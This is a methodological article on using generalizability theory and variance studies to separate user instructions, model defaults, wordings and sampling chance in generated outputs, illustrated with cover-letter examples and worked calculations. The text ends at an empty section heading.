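# Separating what users instruct from what models do by default: variance studies of generated outputs

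## Instructions, defaults and chance in a model's output

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in reply to a request. Researchers use variance studies to investigate why a model's outputs differ. They collect many outputs under varied conditions, score each one on an attribute such as length or formality, and calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with each condition. The method comes from educational testing, where it separates differences between students from differences between exam questions and examiners. Here, it helps separate the effects of a user's request from what the model would have done anyway.

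Suppose a user types "Write a short, formal cover letter for a job as a museum archivist", and the model replies with 180 words in four paragraphs. The letter opens with "I am writing to express my interest", uses American spelling and professes great enthusiasm for the museum's mission. The user asked for a short, formal cover letter for this job, but not for American spelling, four paragraphs or enthusiasm. If the user sends the same request again, the second letter might keep the opening sentence and the spelling but emphasize a different skill.

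An instruction is what the user asks for, regardless of how they phrase it, and a wording is one way to phrase that instruction. A default is what a model does about an attribute, such as spelling, when the user has said nothing about it. Sampling variation is the difference among outputs when the same model receives the same input repeatedly.

A single letter isn't enough to separate instructions, defaults and chance. The user asked for a formal letter and got one, but cover letters tend to be formal whether or not anyone asks, so the word "formal" may have changed nothing. Checking this would require comparing the letter with others written without the word, or with "casual" in its place. The user also asked for a "short" letter and the model produced 180 words, so the length is partly instruction and partly default. The enthusiasm could be a default or chance, and ten more letters would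 probably be enough to determine which.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the leading candidates. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

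$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "express" with a logit of 2 and "convey" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "express" 73% of the time. That rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one early difference can change the rest of the letter.

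A model's reply is one draw from a probability distribution over all possible replies. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, write this as $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$. On their account, a prompt (the text a user sends) shifts the distribution without fixing the result. The model prior is the distribution a model tends towards before a particular instruction shifts it, and defaults are how that prior appears in the model's output. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise, so their pictures are also draws from a distribution.

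A single output is weak evidence about a prompt because the same prompt can produce different outputs. If one prompt yields a dull letter and another a lively one, the second prompt may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. Haase and colleagues point out that a user who dislikes a reply may get a better one by sending the same prompt again.

A model's outputs can differ between runs even at temperature zero, when the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit at every step, a procedure called greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. Then, in giving Feynman's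 birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the sum: adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains. None of these steps is random, but the result looks random to a user because it depends on other people's requests.

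Engineers can fix this, but doing so can slow the model down. When Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 completions came out identical, but in a separate speed test a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 even after some tuning. Another remedy is to calculate with more digits, which brought the variation close to zero in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It is less clear how often the problem occurs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one fixed prompt through a small Qwen3 model under five batch conditions. Only one of them, a batch of eight identical prompts, changed the output, starting at the 58th token. Because the test used a single prompt, it shows that the output can change but not how often it does.

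The bigger problem with temperature zero for a variance study is that it hides how likely the alternatives were. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that greedy decoding picks the top token even when the probabilities are spread widely over many candidates. If "express" leads "convey" by 51% to 49%, nearly every letter generated at temperature zero will contain "express", and a researcher who sees only those letters will mistake a nearly even choice for a firm default.

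Raising the temperature restores variation between outputs, and the amount depends a good deal on the setting the researcher chooses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that, in models that mark essays, the researchers' choice of temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance across repeated markings, depending on the model. An estimate of sampling variation therefore applies to a model at a particular setting and means little if that setting isn't reported.

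### What "the model" includes

Users almost always reach a model through a service. Haase and colleagues list the parts of that service: the architecture, the training data, the later training that shapes the model's manner (often on human ratings of its answers), the decoding settings such as temperature, the serving equipment, and the system prompt. A system prompt is text that the provider places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight, and it may include requests for a friendly tone or bullet points. American spelling in the cover letter could come from the training data, the later training or a line in the system prompt, and a reader can't tell which from the letter alone.

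Haase and colleagues compared 12 models at their providers' default settings, with no system prompt of the researchers' own, instead of running them all at the same settings. They did this partly because the same temperature affects models differently and partly because people actually use the defaults. The choice seems right for a study of users' experience, but it limits what the results can explain. When asked for uses for a plastic bottle, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 14 ideas, while GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150. These counts reflect defaults, since the prompt didn't specify a number. Someone choosing between the products can act on the difference without knowing its cause, but an engineer who wants to change the number needs to know the cause, which the comparison cannot identify.

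When studies measure chance by repeating a request, they also capture the effects of changes in server load and unannounced updates, as Haase and colleagues acknowledge. Results collected through a programming interface may not hold in the same company's chat application, which may use a different system prompt.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educators faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Classical test theory treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. A student may get a low essay mark because of an awkward question, a strict examiner or a bad morning, and the theory combines all of these into one error term. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, recast reliability as the question of how well one can generalize from a single observation to the universe of observations that an investigator would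 have accepted in its place, such as marks given for other questions, by other examiners or on other mornings.

Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call that article the first on the subject. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, say that most researchers date the theory from a 1972 book by the same three writers and Harinder Nanda, but that one could trace its origins to the 1920s.

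In the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) imagines an investigator who wants to measure writing proficiency. Each student writes on several essay questions, and the same raters mark every essay. The students are the object of measurement, which is what the scores are meant to tell apart. A facet is a set of similar conditions of measurement, so the essay questions form one facet and the raters another. The investigator first runs a G (generalizability) study, which estimates the amount of variance due to each source alone, called its variance component.

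In Brennan's invented figures, the variance component is 0.25 for students, 0.06 for questions and 0.02 for raters, so the questions differ in difficulty more than the raters differ in strictness. The rest comes from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, and from a residual. The interaction between students and questions is large, at 0.15, so the ranking of students changes a good deal from one question to the next. The interaction between students and raters is only 0.04, and that between questions and raters is zero. The residual of 0.12 contains the three-way interaction and the effects of everything the investigator did not record.

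A decision (D) study then uses these components to predict how dependable another design would be, without new data. With Brennan's numbers, one question and one rater would rank the students with a coefficient of about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. Three questions and two raters would raise it to 0.74. Adding questions would help more than adding raters, because the questions cause more of the error. Classical theory cannot be used to make this comparison, because it combines all sources of error into one term.

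In a G study of generated outputs, the object of measurement can be the instruction instead of the student, with wordings, models and repeated runs as the facets. Suppose a researcher writes twenty instructions, each in several wordings, runs every wording several times on several models, and scores each output for formality. The G study would estimate how much formality varies between instructions, between wordings of the same instruction, and between runs of the same wording on the same model. It would also estimate interactions, such as an instruction that affects formality in one model but not in another.

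### Signal and error change places

Most applications of the theory to AI have used a different arrangement. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, the models under test take the place of the students. Differences between models are the signal, and a change in their ranking under a new prompt format counts as unreliability. Messing likewise treats prompt wording, the choice of judging model and temperature as sources of "total evaluation error". *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also treats prompts and models as part of the measuring instrument, so variance from either counts as measurement error.

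A reliability estimate can depend heavily on what a study counts as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data in which language models mark written requests by learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a typical reliability of 0.93. When the same marks were analysed with other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error, the coefficient for a single mark was 0.74.

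The usual practice of treating variation between prompts as error makes sense for evaluators, because they want a verdict that holds when the phrasing changes. But a user who asks for a formal letter today and a casual one tomorrow wants the two to differ, so for users, variation between instructions is the signal. Variation between wordings of one instruction is still error, since "Write a formal letter" and "Draft a letter in a formal style" ought to produce the same kind of letter.

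In generalizability theory, any facet of a design can become the object of study. Jean Cardinet and his colleagues set out this idea in the 1970s as the principle of symmetry, which Shavelson and Webb review. For example, an investigator can use the same exam results to compare students or to compare questions. The variance components stay the same, and the investigator decides afterwards which of them to treat as signal.

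Studies of language models differ on which variance they treat as signal. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) takes the AI system as the object of measurement and notes that earlier work took the individual test item, which answers a different question. The closest precedent for treating variance between prompts as signal is *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that models recommend, which puts that variance in the numerator of its coefficient.

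The results of a variance study depend heavily on where the researcher draws the line between an instruction and its wording. Kishore warns that a paraphrase which adds a criterion is no longer a paraphrase but a different instrument. The same applies to requests. A researcher who treats "professional" as a rewording of "formal" will count any difference between the resulting letters as error, while one who treats it as a new instruction will count the same difference as signal.

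The share of variance that Haase and colleagues attribute to prompts combines the model's response to new instructions with its sensitivity to phrasing, because their analysis treats all ten prompts as levels of one factor. One prompt told the model to avoid generic ideas and another told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, while others only reordered the basic request or added spelling mistakes. The minor rewordings scored about the same as the basic request, which suggests that phrasing contributed little in this case.

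### Response and control

A variance study that treats instructions as the signal can address how far outputs respond to instructions, what models do without being instructed, and whether that response amounts to user control. It addresses the first question most directly. The instruction share, the percentage of total output variance due to differences between instructions, is large when changing the request changes the output more than anything else does. A small share is harder to interpret, because the models may not be following the instructions, or the instructions may have had nothing to do with the attribute that the researcher scored.

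The estimates give partial evidence of what models decide without being asked. The number of uses for a plastic bottle showed up as a default because models differed on it so widely. If every model had listed ten uses, there would have been no variance to detect, and finding a default that all models share requires other methods.

Control is the hardest of the three to establish from variance alone. A model that wrote casual letters whenever users asked for formal ones, and formal letters whenever they asked for casual ones, would be useless, but its instruction share would be high because its outputs would respond strongly to instructions. Steerability, meaning how well a user can bring a model's output to a goal, depends on the direction and size of the response, and a variance component does not measure either.

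A similar problem arises in testing. Kishore deliberately built a bias into the simulated data so that every model gave higher marks to longer answers. This bias increased the variance that counted as signal, which raised the reliability coefficients. Overall agreement with human raters also looked fine. The bias showed up only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the models' marks and the human marks grew with answer length.

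## Choosing the instructions, wordings, models and repeats

A G study of generated outputs starts with a list of requests, and the meaning of the results depends heavily on how the researcher chose those requests. In Brennan's account of the theory, each investigator decides which conditions of measurement are acceptable, and others may reasonably disagree. For example, one may want college instructors with doctorates to mark essays and another may want high school teachers, and then neither has much use for the other's results. Researchers who study instructions face the same choice about requests.

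### Which instructions to include

One option is to sample instructions from logs of real chatbot conversations. The results describe what users typically experience but provide little evidence about unusual requests. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, point out that people often ask for a text to be "more formal and longer" and rarely for one that is "more formal but shorter". A model could fail at the rare combination and its average score over real chats would barely change.

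The alternative is to spread the instructions evenly over a range of targets. Chang and colleagues did this for text rewriting. They scored 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and gave rare kinds of passage more weight so that the starting points covered the range evenly. For each passage, they picked three attributes at random and set each target 0.1 to 0.7 away from the starting value. A template turned the targets into words, adding "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The final set had 64 passages with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. They also found requests about all four attributes in real chat logs, so the attributes are realistic even if some combinations are rare.

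This choice affects the instruction share even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model hits any requested level of formality on a ten-point scale, apart from sampling variation with a variance of 1. If five instructions ask for levels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the variance between instructions is 8, and the instruction share is

$$\frac{8}{8+1} = 89\%$$

If the five instructions come from office workers' chats and ask for levels 7, 7, 7, 9 and 9, the variance between instructions is 0.96 and the share falls to 49%. Both figures are correct. The higher one describes how the model handles the whole range, and the lower one describes how much the request matters among those users. Two studies with different populations of instructions can therefore report very different shares for the same model.

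Covering the range evenly seems better for a study of steerability, because users with unusual goals need the model to respond too. It also lets researchers give common requests more weight afterwards, whereas a sample of chats may contain no examples of the rare combinations.

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) keep the structure of a request fixed and change one element that matters, such as the income in a question about tax. They regard this as a stricter test because the model can't rely on other cues to tell the requests apart. This design also limits the results to differences of that kind.

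### Wordings that ask for the same thing

Each instruction needs several wordings, because with only one, researchers can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of its phrasing. They can write the wordings themselves, but their habits then limit the variety. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, leaves less to their discretion. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' answers to political questionnaires, used a translation program to reword the questionnaires by way of German, a language outside the study. The estimates for individual models often changed substantially with the wording. Kunievsky and Evans also used translation to produce their paraphrases.

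Kishore and Messing disagree on whether the wordings may differ in the output format they ask for. Kishore suggests varying the format, along with the order of the criteria and the role the model is told to play. Messing requires the format to stay the same, along with the task, the inserted material, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. Both were writing mainly about models that give marks or verdicts. For generated outputs, Messing's rule is safer because a request for bullet points is an instruction about the output.

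If one wording of an instruction adds a requirement, the variance it causes is wrongly counted in the wording component. Suppose six instructions, each with three wordings, set the tone of a cover letter but leave its length open. A model writes 250 words for every wording except "Write a formal cover letter, nothing long-winded", for which it writes 130. The three formal letters average 210 words and differ from that average by 40, 40 and 80, and the squares of these differences total 9,600. The six sets of three wordings allow 12 independent comparisons between wordings, so the wording component for length is 9,600/12, or 800. The averages of the six instructions differ no more than the variation between wordings would produce, so the estimated instruction component is zero.

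The model followed its instructions, but a reader of those figures would conclude that it ignores them and reacts to phrasing. If the researcher replaces the faulty wording and adds "formal and brief" as a seventh instruction, with three wordings that each produce 130 words, the wording component drops to zero and the instruction component rises to about 2,060.

Messing analyzed a test of multiple-choice questions in which one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the responses to that prompt ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded the prompt, and wording and its interactions then explained 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. If Messing had kept the prompt and marked the truncated responses wrong, the figure would have been 70%.

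Software can catch some of these faults. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of models that act as judges, automatically checks that paired templates call for the same set of answers, that neither reverses the question and that the two are not near-duplicates. These checks cannot establish that a competent reader would take the templates as the same question, so the benchmark assumes they are equivalent.

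People have to judge whether two wordings ask for the same thing, and the criterion they are given matters. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators judged whether about 1,250 pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing", meaning that either question could replace the other without changing the answer. They agreed with an automatic check on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset. This criterion works for questions with a correct answer, but not for requests such as a cover letter, which have no single correct answer.

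*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) has a better rule to adapt for open-ended requests, in which a paraphrase fails if it adds, removes or changes a claim. Replacing "claim" with "requirement" would have caught "nothing long-winded". However, the rule also allows differences of style, which is risky in a study of formality. "Hey, can you knock out a cover letter for me?" makes the same request as "Please write a cover letter", but a model could take the casual phrasing as a hint about tone.

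Annotators should not know which answer suits the study. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators independently judged 328 pairs of instructions before anyone tested a model on them, and their guidance did not hint at an expected rate of agreement. They disagreed on 39 pairs. The researchers reviewed these and accepted 30, found 8 ambiguous about which object they meant, and rejected one that replaced "fork" with "tine".

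Two annotators can each accept most paraphrases and still disagree about which ones are faulty. When two annotators checked 200 of Kunievsky and Evans's paraphrases, one accepted 95% and the other 91%, but they agreed on rejecting only 3 and split on 22 others. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans attribute this to the rarity of rejections, which does lower kappa. But the small overlap in rejections also means that one annotator's verdict is a poor guide to which wordings are faulty. In a small study, rewriting every wording that anyone rejects takes little work.

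Any remaining drift in meaning can distort comparisons between models, although Kunievsky and Evans argue that it affects all models alike because they receive the same prompts. A model that follows instructions closely will react more to an accidental extra requirement than one that ignores it, and will therefore look more sensitive to phrasing.

Comparing pairs can also miss a wording that fits two instructions. To find such wordings, a researcher can shuffle all of them and ask readers who have not seen the design to match each one to an instruction. Some readers might match "Write a polished letter" to "formal" and others to "carefully edited". Matching won't reliably catch an added requirement, since most readers would still match "formal, nothing long-winded" to "formal", so it makes sense to use both matching and pair comparison.

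### Crossing, nesting and the problem of one

In a crossed design, every level of one facet is combined with every level of another, such as when every instruction is sent to every model. If each model received different instructions, a high score could mean either that the model follows instructions well or that its instructions were easy to follow. Crossing also lets researchers estimate the interaction between instructions and models, as when "casual" works on three models and fails on a fourth.

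Wordings are different because each belongs to a single instruction: "Use a casual style" is not a way to ask for a formal letter. They are nested within instructions. With $i$ for instructions, $w$ for wordings, $m$ for models and $r$ for runs, the design is

$$r : \big[(w : i) \times m\big]$$

where the colon means "nested within" and the cross means "crossed with". Each combination of a wording and a model is a cell, and the runs are repeated outputs within it.

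Nesting merges the general effect of a phrasing with its effect on one particular instruction, so a researcher can't tell whether polite requests lengthen all letters or only formal ones. A template with a blank avoids this problem when the instructions share a form. Kunievsky and Evans, for example, inserted 12 values into each of 10 rephrased templates. In *JudgeSense*, by contrast, each test item appears under only two of the five templates for its task, and the design can't support a comparison between templates.

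A facet with a single level causes a more serious problem, which Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls "the problem of one". If all students write on the same question, some will do well because they write well and others because the question suits them. The data can't separate the two, so the apparent variance between students includes the interaction between students and questions. With the figures from Brennan's earlier writing example, a single question and a single rater would appear to give a coefficient of

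$$\frac{0.25+0.15}{0.25+0.15+0.04+0.12} = 0.71$$

when the coefficient for students' writing in general is 0.45.

A study of one model has the same flaw if its conclusions are about models in general, because its instruction component includes whatever is peculiar to that model's response. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, and neither does averaging single-model studies of different models, since each contains the same mixture. Brennan's remedy is an auxiliary study, which can be smaller than the main one, with at least two levels of the missing facet (here, at least two models).

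The choice of tasks matters too. "Be formal" may change a birthday message a lot and a cover letter hardly at all. A study that uses only cover letters can't detect this difference, and its conclusions apply only to cover letters. Testing every instruction on a second task as well would reveal the difference, but it doubles the number of outputs.

If a cell has only one run and a wording produces an unusually casual letter from one model, the cause may be a real interaction or chance. Separating the two causes requires at least two runs per cell. A simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab shows that one run per cell badly inflates the estimated interaction, and that the estimate approaches the true value only as the number of runs increases.

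Collecting more than five responses per cell may add little. Kunievsky and Evans collected 25 per cell, then repeated their analysis with random subsets of 20, 15, 10 and 5. The average instruction share stayed between 38.2% and 38.7%, and the wording share between 15.7% and 15.9%. However, their design had 120 cells for each of 24 questions, and a study with fewer cells has less data to average over.

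Runs are normally nested within cells, because the third letter from one cell has no connection with the third from another. *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to the aiEvalR software package, instead simulates runs as a crossed facet, so each run has an effect shared by all cases. That makes sense if each run is a round of data collection on a particular day, because a change in the service could affect every output from that day.

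### Models as a random or a fixed facet

Suppose again that "casual" works on three models and fails on a fourth. For a claim about language models in general, models are a random facet, and the failure adds uncertainty because the next model might behave like either group. A user who has already chosen a model only needs to know how that one behaves, so models are a fixed facet and the interaction between instruction and model is part of the answer.

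Messing treats wordings as random and models as fixed, because researchers usually pick models deliberately and have no wider population in mind. In Kishore's simulated data, treating the models as fixed raised the coefficient for a design with four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is valid only for those three models.

Having few models is another reason to treat the model facet as fixed. Kishore's estimate of the variance between three models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136, which is too wide to be useful. *Fixed or random*, an ecological simulation study, cites rules of thumb that ask for at least five to eight levels in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and notes that these thresholds seem arbitrary. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* reports that with fewer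 than five levels, the estimated variance may collapse to zero. Four models therefore provide little support for claims about models in general, particularly if their developers train on overlapping data. It is better to treat the models as fixed and report results for each one.

### A baseline and a pair of opposites

A study of defaults needs a condition in which the prompt doesn't mention the attribute being measured, because some outputs have that attribute without being asked. Cover letters, for example, tend to be formal anyway. The study also needs instructions in opposite directions, such as more formal and less formal, because a model's output may change easily in one direction but not the other.

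In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement to test personality traits such as conscientiousness. They asked each model whether it would say certain things, first with no steering, then after statements that pushed it towards the trait, and finally after statements that pushed it away. Many models started out closer to one end of a trait, and many were easier to steer in one direction than the other.

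Suppose a model's letters score 8 out of 10 for formality when the user says nothing about tone, 9 when the user asks for a formal letter and 3 when the user asks for a casual one. The two instructions produce scores six points apart, but only the baseline shows that "casual" accounts for five of those points. The model may respond weakly to "formal", or its baseline may be too close to the top of the scale to rise much. Miehling and colleagues allow for this limited room by measuring how far the baseline lies from each end of the scale.

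The baseline needs several wordings too, for example "Write a cover letter for a job as a museum archivist" and "Draft a cover letter for a museum archivist post". Otherwise, what looks like a default may only appear with one wording.

### Settings and updates

The system prompt and the place where the instruction appears should stay the same throughout. Miehling and colleagues put their steering statements in the system prompt, which suits a study of developer control. Most users can only type in the message box, so a study of user control should put the instruction there. Messing counts the software around an agent, including its system prompt and tools, as another variant of the prompt. For a study of user control, it seems better to treat this software as a separate fixed facet, because users don't choose it the way they choose their words.

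Reasoning settings, which let a model work through a problem before it answers, also need a separate factor. Messing warns that changing these settings can change what a study measures, and that his framework assigns any variance from the reasoning itself to the residual. The simplest solution is to treat a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two models.

Temperature changes the shares directly. Kunievsky and Evans set it to 1 for every model, and when they lowered it to 0.5 or 0.2, the residual variance shrank, especially in the smaller models. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise the instruction share without improving how the model responds. Kishore notes that a low temperature makes repeated runs agree but does not reduce differences between prompts or models. A study of users' experience can keep the providers' defaults, as Haase and colleagues did,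 while a study of temperature itself can include two or three values as a fixed facet.

To guard against unannounced updates, Kishore recommends recording version identifiers and dates, keeping the raw outputs, and using models with downloadable weights where possible. If all the formal letters are collected first and the provider updates the model halfway through, the update will look like an effect of the instruction. Collecting one run of every cell in random order before starting the next round spreads the update's effect over all the instructions.

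### A layout with 360 outputs

A small study of cover letters might use six instructions: no mention of tone or length, formal, casual, short, long, and formal but short. These include a baseline, two pairs of opposites and one of the rarer combinations. Researchers can also check whether a request about length changes the tone. Writing each instruction in three ways gives 18 prompts. Testing these on four models gives 72 cells, and five runs per cell give 360 outputs.

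| Facet | Levels | Place in the design | Treatment | Outputs added by one more level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 6 | Crossed with models | Random, as an approximation | 60 |
| Wordings | 3 per instruction | Nested in instructions, crossed with models | Random | 120 (one more wording for every instruction) |
| Models | 4 | Crossed with instructions and wordings | Fixed | 90 |
| Runs | 5 per cell | Nested in cells | Random | 72 |

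The researcher picked the instructions by hand, so treating them as random is an approximation. Strictly, the instruction component describes only the spread among these six instructions. A larger study could draw its instructions at random from a defined range.

An extra run is among the easier additions, but it usually adds the least information. The layout already provides 288 independent comparisons between runs, but only 12 between wordings and 5 between instructions. Cutting the runs from five to two would allow 15 instructions with the same total of 360 outputs, though someone would have to write and check 45 wordings instead of 18. Five runs are still useful for examining defaults, because they give 15 baseline letters from each model.

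Kishore's simulation suggests the same for scores. Five runs of one prompt on one model raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Messing found steeply diminishing returns in a real safety benchmark. Using three prompts and three judging models cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design, and a full crossing with eight repeats cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. He recommends running a small crossed pilot to find which facet contributes most of the variance before enlarging any of them.

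## Scoring the outputs

A researcher who has collected 360 cover letters must score the text before calculating variance. Kunievsky and Evans use the term "value function" for a rule that turns each response into a number, a category or a list of numbers. The choice of rule matters because the analysis can only detect differences that the rule records.

### Counted features

The simplest rule is to count something, such as words. Slightly more elaborate formulas combine several counts. The Flesch–Kincaid reading grade, for example, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

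$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a letter with 18 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word a grade level of 11.5. Software gives the same letter the same grade every time, so the scoring adds no random variation. But the formula ignores meaning, so shuffling the words within every sentence would make the letter unreadable without changing its grade.

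Ordinary software should do the counting, because language models are bad at it. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models to count specific terms, such as names, dates and sums of money, in transcripts of companies' earnings calls and divide by the total number of words. The models' median counts of specific terms ranged from 12 to 100. Their word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. One model, according to its output, had divided the number of characters by 4.5. Substituting the true word totals raised the average rank correlation between the models' ratios from 0.23 to 0.47.

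### Ratings

No simple count measures enthusiasm or tact, so researchers ask human raters or judge models to score them. A judge model typically receives a definition of the attribute, a numerical scale and the text, and returns a score.

Ratings cover far more attributes than counts do, but they depend on the rater. Messing used data in which nine people judged whether 50 answers about state institutions favoured one country over another. Individuals agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine judgments combined had a reliability of 0.85. Ratings can also be too coarse. If a judge gives 4 out of 5 to nearly every competent cover letter, a request for a "slightly more formal" one will seem to have no effect.

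### Categories and entropy

Some attributes have no natural order. A letter might close with "Sincerely", "Best wishes" or "Cheers", and numbering these 1, 2 and 3 would make the variance depend on an arbitrary choice. Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a category is. If category $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

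An even choice between two closings has an entropy of 1 bit, and a closing that never changes has an entropy of 0. With $v$ for the category, $i$ for the instruction and $w$ for the wording, total entropy splits into three parts:

$$H(v) = I(v;i) + I(v;w \mid i) + H(v \mid i,w)$$

The first part is the mutual information between instruction and category, which is how much knowing the instruction reduces the unpredictability of the category. The second is the further reduction from knowing the wording, and the third is the unpredictability that remains.

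Suppose a study has two instructions, "formal" and "casual", with two wordings each, and every letter closes with either "Sincerely" or "Cheers". The two formal wordings produce "Sincerely" 100% and 80% of the time, and the two casual wordings produce it 0% and 20% of the time. Overall the closings split evenly, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Within each instruction they split 90% to 10%, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the instruction accounts for the other 0.53 bits, or 53%. Within a single wording the average entropy is 0.36 bits, so wording accounts for 0.11 bits, or 11%, and chance accounts for the remaining 36%.

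With only two categories, an analyst can also code the same data as 0 and 1 and use ordinary variance. The shares are then 64% for instruction, 4% for wording and 32% for chance. Both calculations are valid, but an instruction share from an entropy study isn't comparable with one from a variance study.

Entropy treats all categories as equally different, so a switch from "Sincerely" to "Yours truly" counts as much as a switch to "Cheers". It also requires someone to sort the outputs into categories first, as *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) points out. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) does this by grouping responses that have the same meaning. The score then depends partly on the grouping, since a stricter standard for "same meaning" produces more categories.

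With only five letters per cell, the closings also look more predictable than they are. If a model is equally likely to use either of two closings, the entropy calculated from five letters averages 0.83 bits instead of 1. Most of the shortfall ends up in the wording component, so wording seems to matter more than it does.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The distance between two outputs' embeddings measures how much the outputs differ. Kunievsky and Evans define the total variance of a set of embeddings as the average squared distance from their mean. This total splits into instruction, wording and residual parts, just as the variance of a single number does.

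Embeddings are useful when nobody knows in advance which attributes will change, but they don't show what changed. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for tone. Topic has a variance of 9 between instructions and 1 within them. Tone has none between instructions and 2 within them. The instruction share of the whole embedding is

$$\frac{9+0}{(9+1)+(0+2)} = 75\%$$

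although the instructions had no effect on tone. In a study that includes letters for archivists and letters for nurses, a high share might mean little more than that the letters mention different jobs.

Another option is to measure each output's distance from an ideal response, which gives a single number related to what the user wanted. However, someone has to write the ideal response, and a letter that is too stiff can get the same score as one that is too chatty. Chang and colleagues instead measure distance from a goal on several named attributes, which also shows the direction in which an output missed.

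### One letter, several shares

The instruction share depends on the attribute being scored as well as on the model. Suppose half of the requests ask for a short letter and half for a long one. The short letters average 150 words and the long ones average 400, and the variance in length within each group is 400. The variance between the groups is 15,625, so the instruction share for length is about 98%. If both groups average 8 out of 10 for formality, the instruction share for formality is zero.

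The same letters look driven by instructions when the researcher scores length and by defaults when the researcher scores formality, because the users gave instructions about length and left tone to the model. It is best to score the attributes that the instructions mention and at least one that they don't.

### How a scorer's behaviour passes for the model's

Suppose a judge model tends to rate long letters as more formal. When users ask for long letters and get them, the judge gives those letters higher formality scores, and the analysis then attributes to the instruction a change in tone that no human reader would notice. If the judge scores one model's style higher, that bias appears as a difference between models. If the judge's errors are random, they look like sampling variation in the letters.

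Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that when a study uses one judge with one prompt, the judge's errors have no variance component of their own and merge with the other components. Zhu built short science answers that each contained some of the ten claims on a checklist, often with a sentence on a neighbouring point in place of a missing claim, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which claims were present. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge got 4.72% of the checklist items wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 with the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 with the correct ones. Part of this match was luck, because clustered errors raised the coefficient about as much as scattered errors would have lowered it. A researcher with only the judge's verdicts could not have known that the judge had made errors.

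### Brand answers in eight languages

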